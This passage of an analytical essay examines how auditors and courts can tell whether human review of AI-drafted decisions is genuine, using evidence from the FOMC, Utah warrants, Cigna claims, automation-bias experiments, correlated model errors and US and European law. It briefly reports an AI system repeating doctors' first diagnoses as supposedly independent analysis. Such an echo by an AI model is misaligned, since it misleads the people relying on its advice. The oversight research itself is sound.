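Research has also not established threshold scores for high and low deliberative quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell note. The Commons debate averaged about 4 out of 6 on a shortened version of the index, but without thresholds it is unclear whether that is adequate. The scores are more useful for comparisons, for example between a cabinet's debates before and after it started receiving AI-written proposals.

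A language model could score every meeting far more cheaply than two professors could, but its raw agreement with human coders would be a poor test of it. Nobody in the Commons debate offered a compromise, so a program that gave every speech 0 for constructive politics, without reading any of them, would have matched the human coders perfectly. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

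kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The human coders agreed 89% of the time on respect for counterarguments. They would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, so kappa was only moderate, at 0.56. Anyone proposing to score a cabinet's debates with a model should report kappa for each category, measured on that cabinet's own transcripts against people who have not seen the model's scores. Two human coders should also score the same speeches, because a model is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with each other. If the same AI system also drafts ministers' speaking notes, it would be scoring text it wrote.

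### What publication did to the Federal Reserve's meetings

The best evidence on how officials talk when they expect an audience comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. The Federal Reserve had taped these meetings since the 1970s to help staff write minutes, and committee members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the Chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, and later decided to publish transcripts of future meetings after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said when they knew people would.

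*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) followed 19 members from 1989 to 1997. After the change, the average member spoke about 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seemed to be reading out prepared remarks. However, the Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and the economy was also changing.

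Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing newer and more experienced members in the same meetings. Editing and economic news should affect both groups, but publication should affect newer members more because they still have more of a reputation to build. The table shows how newer members' behaviour changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The percentages are shares of the average before publication.

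| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | 48% more | 78% more |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower range |
| Language associated with dissent | Not measured | Less |

In their remarks on the economy, which members prepare in advance, newer members cited more data and raised subjects that others had not. In the less scripted discussion of policy, they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to the Chair's position. Publication seems to have made them better prepared and more conformist.

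To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues checked whether the topics a member raised turned up later in other people's remarks. After publication, topics raised by newer members were picked up by others more often, including by Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as important as the loss from conformity. I would be more cautious, since colleagues may take up a topic without making a better decision.

 

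Numbers in a cabinet minister's speech would be weaker evidence of preparation than numbers in a Federal Reserve official's speech were in the 1990s. The official had to gather them or ask staff to do it, whereas a minister can now get them from the same AI system that wrote the proposal.

### How long review takes

An auditor can compare the time between an official opening a dossier and approving it with the least time needed to read it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites a review of 190 studies which found that adults silently read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute on average. At 240 words a minute, a 40-page dossier with 400 words on each page takes about 67 minutes to read. Even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to skimming, it takes about 25 minutes. A minister who first opens the dossier eight minutes before approving it has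 not read it in full.

Twelve such dossiers would take more than 13 hours to read at the ordinary speed. Ministers can reasonably divide the reading or leave some of it to their staff, but at least one person's log should then exceed the floor for each dossier. The length of the meeting can't substitute for these logs, because most people read beforehand. Even exceeding the floor proves little, since a file can be open on a screen while nobody is reading it.

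Utah has unusually good data on review times because police there apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when they decide. De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed 33,465 reviews from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading all of them in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

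Some fast approvals have innocent explanations. Court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge might already have read and refused an earlier version, or that an officer might have filed several applications with the same facts. But these cases don't explain why approvals are fast in general. When de Figueiredo and colleagues counted only first submissions, the median approval time rose by just three seconds, and when they left out near-duplicates it fell slightly. Electronic filing does not seem to be the cause either, because the median was 2 minutes and 12 seconds in 84 warrant proceedings observed for a 1985 study.

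Judges also spent about as long on short applications as on long ones (the correlation between length and time was 0.07). This is more worrying than the median, because people normally take longer to read longer documents. But a few files left open for hours could hide a link between length and time, and length did help predict time in some analyses that controlled for other factors.

Denials took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. A judge who has spotted a problem may slow down to confirm it, so this difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more problems. De Figueiredo and colleagues do not know how long a proper review should take. They reject the idea that the judges were purely rubber-stamping, because judges initially denied about 6% of applications, but they suspect that judges catch the worst applications and miss subtler faults.

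An average review time can also measure something other than reading. ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were reportedly signing off groups of claims that a computer program had already reviewed, so the 1.2 seconds is the time taken to sign a group divided by the number of claims in it. Cigna told Becker's, for *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that this account mischaracterised a process for speeding up payment of routine, low-cost screenings. Whatever the purpose, nobody can examine a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures added no real check on individual claims.

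### What survives of the draft

If a body keeps both the AI system's draft and the final text, an auditor can calculate how much of the draft survived. The simplest measure is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the final version, but it can be badly misleading. For example, a 12-word draft rule might read, "The agency may refuse a licence if the applicant has unpaid fines." Changing "may" to "must" keeps 92% of the words but removes the agency's discretion. Rewriting the rule as "The agency can turn down anyone who owes fines when they apply for a licence" keeps only 42% of the words but leaves the substance unchanged.

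A better method is to break both versions into provisions, each stating who must or may do what, under which conditions, by when and at what cost. The auditor then counts how many provisions differ. This distinguishes changes in policy from changes in style. A cabinet can rewrite half the words of a bill without changing any of its 30 provisions, or it can halve a fine and exempt small firms by altering two sentences.

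A good draft may survive careful review mostly unchanged, so it is more revealing when obvious mistakes survive. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen warrants and found many with missing addresses, grammatical errors or confusing passages, most often because the judge seemed to have reused the police officer's exact words. Nearly all of these warrants still met the legal standard, so the copying was usually harmless.

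In another case, an officer who wanted to search a phone mistakenly entered "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises on the form. The judge approved the application in 39 seconds, apparently letting the software copy the officer's entries into the warrant. The warrant named no owner or place, so on its face it allowed police to seize anybody's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The officer presumably knew which phone to take, but the uncorrected mistake is much better evidence that nobody read the warrant properly than unchanged text alone would have been.

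An auditor can look for the same thing in policy papers by listing the errors that later readers found in a final text and checking which were already in the AI's draft. Errors carried over from the draft work like accidental planted errors, but the list includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

### Whether the reasons fit the case

Formulaic reasons could be given for almost any decision. "The Cabinet has considered the proposal carefully and is satisfied that it is proportionate and in the public interest" could accompany a bus subsidy or a new prison, while "The Cabinet preferred buses to shared taxis because most of the taxis cannot carry wheelchairs" fits only a particular transport decision. One way to test for formulas is to remove the titles from ten decisions and ask an outsider to match each set of reasons to its proposal. Random matching gets one right on average,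 however many decisions there are, so an outsider who matches only one or two has learned almost nothing from the reasons.

Software can do a rougher version of this on a large archive. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items, such as words, that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. De Figueiredo and colleagues used it to compare applications that Utah police wrote. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, 51% of the applications that judges approved within a minute were more than 90% similar to another application. The share was about the same in the full sample, so repetition did not distinguish the fastest approvals.

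To apply the measure to a cabinet's reasons, an auditor would first need to remove standard wording, which made up 188 of the 979 words in a typical Utah application. The auditor would also need to check whether the cases are as similar as the reasons, because similar cases deserve similar reasons. Two nearly identical licence renewals with nearly identical reasons are no cause for concern. If two proposals have little in common but the reasons for approving them are nearly identical, the body is probably using a formula.

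Specific reasons may still fail to support the decision. One Utah officer asked for DNA from two people in a car because police had found a stolen gun under the passenger's seat. The application gave facts about the case but did not explain what the DNA would help to prove, and the judge approved it. An outsider could easily match those reasons to the case, but they would score only 1 out of 3 for justification on the Discourse Quality Index because they are not linked to the request for DNA.

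### Deliberation performed for the record

Members can easily produce any of these traces on purpose. If they know that coders will score their speeches, they can prepare two linked reasons, compliment an opponent and suggest a small compromise. The real argument may then move elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that Federal Reserve officials settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting instead of casting conflicting votes, and notes that the governors in Washington accounted for only 4 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. If so, members may have seriously debated an issue the day before a meeting with a dull transcript, or may stage a lively debate about a decision they have already made.

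Time is even easier to fake, because a reviewer only has to leave a file open. In 2019 Utah's courts resisted a proposal that judges prove they read warrants, saying there was no evidence that judges were violating anyone's rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). A minimum screen time would have been poor proof anyway. Managers can also push review times down. An article republished by PNHP, a doctors' advocacy group, describes Cigna dashboards in 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some Cigna doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. A log of four-minute reviews may therefore reflect the target more than the difficulty of the cases.

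AI makes edits and written reasons much easier to fake. A minister's office could have a model reword a draft until only 40% of its words remain, without changing any provision, and then write two pages of reasons that mention the right villages, costs and objections. Before treating specific reasons as a sign of deliberation, an auditor could ask the same model to write reasons for the opposite decision. If those are equally specific, the original reasons are not evidence that anyone weighed the case.

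Short, unannounced interviews would be harder to prepare for. Soon after a vote, the auditor could ask a randomly chosen minister, without papers, what the policy costs, which alternative came closest and what would have changed their vote. Ministers could still memorise a briefing, but they would have to learn something about every proposal. Delaying the publication of transcripts is a weaker safeguard, since members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would stay private for five years.

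## Whether reviewers have information of their own

Suppose an AI system prepares a dossier for a regional health board, recommending that a small hospital close its emergency department at night. According to the text, four patients arrive on an average night, but a table in the appendix gives nine. Any member who reads both can catch the contradiction without knowing the hospital. The dossier also leaves out that snow blocks the road to the next hospital on about 20 nights each winter. Nothing in the dossier conflicts with this fact, so rereading it won't reveal the omission. The system might answer correctly if asked about the road, but a member would first have to think of asking.

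Of the four conditions for substantive ratification, information is probably the hardest to meet. A government can change the law to give a board the power to refuse, and shorten the agenda to give it time to read. But someone has to gather new information for every subject, and members who lack it usually can't tell that they do.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking members to record a judgment in advance preserves what they already think before the system's answer can displace it, though it gives them no new facts. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing their own answer,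 waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, designs the researchers call cognitive forcing.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing, a loss that roughly offset the gain on the meals the AI got wrong. The results pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they are not evidence for judging first in particular.

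Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who had more liking for and trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong. A government that asked its ministers which procedure they preferred might therefore drop the one that protected them from the AI's mistakes.

Studies that vary whether people judge before or after seeing advice have found smaller benefits. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's findings either on screen from the start or hidden until they had made a provisional diagnosis. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% against 96%). Those who judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate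 overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

People may simply become attached to their first answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after allowing for which answer was right. Constant advice may also be easy to ignore. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had participants estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants accepted an algorithm's estimate about 31% of the time when it followed every judgment, and about 68% of the time when it followed only a random selection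 of judgments.

A person's first answer can also influence an AI system's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors scored about the same whether they or the AI diagnosed the patient first (82% and 85%). But doctors who went first gave their answers to the system, which was then supposed to produce an independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. Ministers should therefore record their first views where the AI system can't read them, because it may otherwise repeat those views as if they were independent advice.

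*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a simple form on which the reviewer enters a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0% to 100% before any AI output appears. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or entrenches a wrong first view. An auditor would want the form either way, because it supplies the blind agreement needed to calculate influence.

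### Getting members to share what they know

Group members may have useful information and never mention it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The group had to combine these private ratings to find the best candidate. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, and all three members chose that candidate in 33% of these groups.

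The share rose to 57% with an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. The facilitator did not know the ratings. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed 2.3 of the six. The design can't show which of the facilitator's three activities helped. The participants were also strangers in a text chat, whereas ministers may have political reasons for keeping information to themselves. Still, a chair could try the simplest version without AI, by asking each minister what they know about the proposal that is not in the dossier.

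### Analysts who work for the body

If nobody on the health board has driven the road in winter, neither early judgments nor better discussion will reveal that snow blocks it, and the board will need to send someone to find out.

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so it would not have to depend on the president's staff for budget estimates. It is hard to tell how often this separate analysis changes votes, because nobody can observe the same Congress without the office. In March 2017 the office estimated that a House bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. House leaders withdrew the bill for lack of votes. In May the House passed an amended version before the office had published an estimate for it, which shows that a body can employ good analysts and still decide before they report. The Senate rejected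 its own version in July. The estimates probably helped the bill's opponents, but many members had other reasons for their votes.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County rejected the tool's wrong labels more often than its right ones, which is clearer evidence that independent access to records can change decisions. But those staff looked up the records themselves, while ministers would depend on their analysts to notice a problem and would have to be willing to listen to them.

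Separate analysts can also miss what the drafter missed. An analyst who checks the hospital dossier against the same admissions database, or asks the same AI system to check it, will probably miss the road as well. Checking every dossier from scratch would cost too much, but the board could have its analysts rebuild the most important ones and a random tenth of the rest from other sources. The officials who run the AI system would then not know which dossiers would be rebuilt.

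### Critics and dissenting advisers

A critic may persuade group members to question a proposal even without new facts, but the AI devil's advocates that Chiang and colleagues tested helped only slightly. In their experiment, 120 small groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. Groups whose critic argued against the model's recommendation and replied to members' points were slightly more accurate than groups without a critic (p = 0.047). But none of the four kinds of critic significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, and the gain in accuracy came mainly from cases where the skewed data had not made the model unreliable.

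Groups with an interactive critic of the AI were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance the lowest. They also thought less of their teammates' information. The critic ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would argue much better.

AI critics may help junior members more than they improve decisions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups, each made up of one "junior" and three "seniors". AI-written counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and members more satisfied. In another version, where juniors could also send the AI private objections that it reworded and posted as its own, the juniors took part more but felt less safe. A cabinet that wants new ministers to contradict the prime minister should therefore be careful about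 letting them do so anonymously through the AI system.

Dissent can change people's answers without making them more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of simple AI models on three prediction tasks. The table shows what happened when a person's first answer conflicted with the majority of a three-model panel, with ranges covering the three tasks.

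| | All three models agreed | One model dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right and kept their answer | 21–42% | 60–75% |
| Person was wrong and switched to the right answer | 54–90% | 31–46% |

A dissenting model made people more likely to keep their first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Someone who looked only at the top row would conclude that dissent protects people from bad advice.

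### When models make the same mistake

A second AI system is most useful as a check when its mistakes differ from the first system's. Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the second system also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are right 85% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time, so about 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

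Current evidence suggests that AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent thinkers too. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so using the two most accurate models may not provide two independent opinions.

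Comparing models with people helps test whether models make the same errors only because some questions have tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasting questions and found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three equally accurate forecasters have no common bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8% at a correlation of 0.77 and by about 32% at 0.2. A cabinet that consulted three models about economic growth would therefore gain much less accuracy than one that consulted three equally skilled people.

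A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. However, on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so some model had the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority was wrong. Ministers should therefore see which models disagreed and why, although many of those disagreements would be false alarms.

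### Measuring access to information

An auditor can start with the share of evidence in the minutes that did not come from the AI's dossier. Suppose the minutes of the health board's meeting record 20 pieces of evidence, 16 of which are in the dossier. The other four are a letter from the ambulance service about the blocked road, a doctor's account of staffing, and two newspaper figures. The newspaper took its figures from the admissions database that the AI system used, so only two of the 20 pieces are independent, and the share is 10% rather than 20%.

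A low share can also mean that the dossier was complete, and members could raise the share by citing trivia. Having members list relevant outside facts on their forms before the meeting would help show what they could have mentioned. If they listed ten and only two came up, the board has more trouble sharing information than obtaining it. Córdova and colleagues counted facts similarly, by coding which public and private ratings each message mentioned.

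The number of real alternatives also matters. The Australian bank board's papers rarely set out a different policy. The hospital dossier lists four options: close at night now, close at night in six months, close altogether, or stay open. The law forbids closing altogether, and a six-month delay is barely a different policy, so there is only one real alternative to the recommendation. The dossier omits the option used in a neighbouring region, which keeps a similar department open at night with nurses and a doctor on call. An auditor should count only the options that are lawful, affordable and different in substance, and ask an outside expert which options are missing.

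The auditor can test whether members can query the underlying data by asking them for a figure that is not in the dossier, such as how many patients arrived on nights when the road was blocked. If members can ask only the AI system, they still depend on it for the answer. Access to the admissions records is of little use if the board's analyst needs nine days to search them and the vote is in four. The records also leave out people who needed help but could not reach the hospital, so even prompt access has limits.

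### Whether the extra information is noise

A sceptic could object that extra information may only lead reviewers to make more mistakes. The bail studies partly support this, since most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and only a minority seemed to use their extra information well.

In data from an earlier experiment, Noti and Chen found that people's first estimate of a defendant's risk was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers have information of their own, because a person can be closer without knowing anything about the defendant. About 70% of the defendants in the data behind the algorithm kept to the terms of their release. For all of those defendants, someone who estimated every risk at 0% would be closer to the outcome than an algorithm that always answered 30%.

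Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested the effect of extra information in an experiment with radiologists. Contextual information about the patient improved their performance on average, but an AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own information, which can lead people to count the same evidence twice. So additional facts can help experts even when they combine those facts badly with an AI's advice.

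A policy body can also check its members' information more easily than a court can check a judge's hunch. If a board member says that snow blocks the road, colleagues can look at the highway department's records before the vote, but they have no similar way to check a member's bad feeling about the closure. If the board recorded which outside claims changed votes, its analysts could check a year later how many were true.

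## Regulators, AI-drafted rules and the legal tests for human review

US agencies have begun to draft regulations with AI, and courts do not appear to have decided how much of the thinking must be done by the officials who sign them. Some existing legal tests could apply, but those that cover policy decisions leave officials a lot of freedom in how they review a proposal. The tests with detailed criteria for a reviewer's time, information and authority mostly cover decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job.

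### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini model could draft federal regulations. ProPublica reported the plan the following month, based on department records and interviews with six employees. According to notes of a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough" and said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, whereas complex rules can take months or years.

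The presenter in December said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, which one employee took to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". As a demonstration, the presenter entered a topic that an audience member had suggested. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one employee recalled, seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. A proofreader could hardly miss that omission, but only someone who knew the crash data would question a safety limit based on the wrong data.

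Staff objected that rule-writing requires expertise in the subject and in existing law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, leaving fewer experts to check the drafts.

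These reports show what the department's leaders wanted, but not how carefully anyone reviews the results. A draft that takes 20 minutes to produce leaves officials almost all of the 30 days for review, if they use them. A proposed rule also has to go through White House review and usually public comment before it binds anyone, and commenters may catch mistakes that the department missed.

By January, the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to an employee briefed on it. There seems to be no public count of the rules Gemini has drafted since then, or any record of what staff changed. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing. Other agencies are also using AI in similar work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*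 (2026) describes tools that sort public comments and a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX in regulatory work, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that by July, concern was growing that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

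At an event on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough staff and contractors. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to work under continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

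Rojas was talking about IT and network security, where letting software act alone may be sensible if staff can quickly reverse a mistake. He was not proposing to drop human approval of regulations. A shortage of reviewers also affects rulemaking, where the law still requires an official to approve the result.

### What American courts can ask

The leading American case on rubber-stamping outside advice is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had to decide which parts of their networks local telephone companies must lease to competitors, and it left some of that decision to state regulators. A federal appeals court ruled that an agency can usually delegate decisions to its own staff but needs authority from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. An agency may collect facts and policy advice from outsiders as long as it makes the final decision itself,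 but it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice. A vague claim that it kept final authority does not make the delegation lawful.

It is unclear whether a language model counts as an outsider. A court might treat Gemini as a tool, like a spreadsheet, or compare its work to that of a junior employee. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) relies instead on the ordinary duties of rulemaking. An agency must consider the relevant factors, explain its decision, respond to public comments, and avoid prejudging important questions. Ascher argues that an agency can't meet these duties by proofreading a model's output, and must independently confirm that the reasoning is complete and reliable. He calls such arguments reasonable but "untested". They could succeed even against a rule with no mistakes, because the agency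 may still have approved it without a real review.

Proving that it did so would be very hard, because of a series of Supreme Court cases about the Kansas City stockyards. Firms that sold livestock on commission complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. In the first *Morgan* case, in 1936, the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift, read the firms' briefs and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Court accepted this as adequate consideration but struck down the order for other reasons. In 1941 it added that nobody should have questioned him about his reasoning, just as nobody may question a judge that way.

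Lower courts have applied this protection even when the timing looked suspicious. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a new head of the Food and Drug Administration had signed complex vitamin regulations less than two weeks after taking office. The challengers wanted to question him about whether he had considered the objections, but the court did not think the timing was enough to allow it. An auditor who compares review times with reading times would want to investigate such a case.

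Courts make an exception if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, after internal documents showed that officials had contrived it. A careless approval of an AI draft would not usually leave evidence like that.

American courts therefore mainly test the written reasons. They can strike down a rule that overlooks an important problem or contradicts the evidence, sometimes after very close reading. But they have few ways to discover that nobody at the agency examined a well-argued rule. The *Morgan* protection serves a good purpose, because without it every losing party could demand to cross-examine the official who decided. However, the judges who created it could assume that somebody had worked through the case to write several hundred pages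 of reasons. That assumption is much weaker when a model can produce those pages in 20 minutes.

Access to the drafts would help, but American agencies can usually keep internal drafts confidential, and how that applies to a model's output and the instructions behind it is uncertain. The agency may not have all the relevant records either. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that the federal rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to making AI companies disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. It concludes that agencies generally can't buy a model under those rules and also meet their duties in rulemaking. That conclusion seems too strong when the model is used for drafting, because an official can check a draft's claims against statutes and studies without knowing how the model was trained. It is more persuasive when the model's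 output is itself the evidence, such as a forecast of accidents under a new rule.

### A British minister's duty to inquire

British courts look more closely at what the decision-maker knew. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary ordered the council to carry it out, and the House of Lords ruled that the order was unlawful. For Lord Diplock, the issue was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Courts now apply this *Tameside* duty to public decisions generally, including policy.

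The duty seems well suited to AI recommendations. If a health board approved the night closure of an emergency department without asking how patients would reach the next hospital, a court could consider whether it should have asked. But judges give decision-makers a lot of latitude. In a 2014 challenge to plans to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that a public body decides for itself how much to inquire, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. The health board might well win if its papers contained no hint of a problem with the road.

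Two other cases would make it harder for ministers to rely on information held by other people or systems. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever the department's officials know. Ministers must personally be told anything so relevant that the law requires them to consider it. The court upheld the ban because the omitted information was not important enough to meet that test. By the same logic, a minister probably wouldn't count as having considered a fact that was in an AI system's files but missing from the briefing.

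In the other case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), officers checked each match from the force's facial recognition software before acting on it. The Court of Appeal held that these checks did not satisfy the force's duty to consider equality. The force should also have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though the manufacturer treated its training data as a trade secret. The court was right to require this separate check, since such bias rarely shows in a single match.

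When a decision is challenged in court, British public bodies must also explain candidly how they reached it. This often means disclosing the briefing that went to the minister. The briefing is good evidence of what information was available, but it does not prove that the minister read it.

### Meaningful involvement in decisions about people

Data protection law tests more directly whether a human took part. In the UK, Article 22A of the data protection regulation, in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The article covers only significant decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan. A decision without meaningful involvement may still be lawful, but the person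 gains rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result.

In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This is a sensible use of the override rate, because a high rate of agreement leads to a request for more evidence rather than a verdict. In its audit materials, the regulator also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data to see whether they reject the resulting output. This is the only legal or regulatory test discussed here that involves planted errors.

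European Union law has a similar rule, and the EU's highest court has applied it to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

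The *SCHUFA* judgment therefore gives less weight to who formally decides than to what determines the outcome. But a bank that independently checked applicants' income and debts might refuse most of the same people without relying on the score. The judgment leaves national courts to decide how much reliance is too much.

In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered a challenge by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what this review contributed, and that the human role seemed little more than symbolic. Uber knew its procedures much better than the drivers did, so it was reasonable to expect the company to describe them.

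In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published practical guidance on human review, with questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's management. The authority warns that time pressure, missing information or a confusing interface can make a review symbolic. A cabinet could easily adapt these questions, although the law behind them does not cover cabinet policy.

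### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Under Article 14, suppliers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

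A supplier would mostly use design documents, instructions and test results to prove compliance. These could show that an overseer is able to reject bad output, but not that the overseer actually rejects it.

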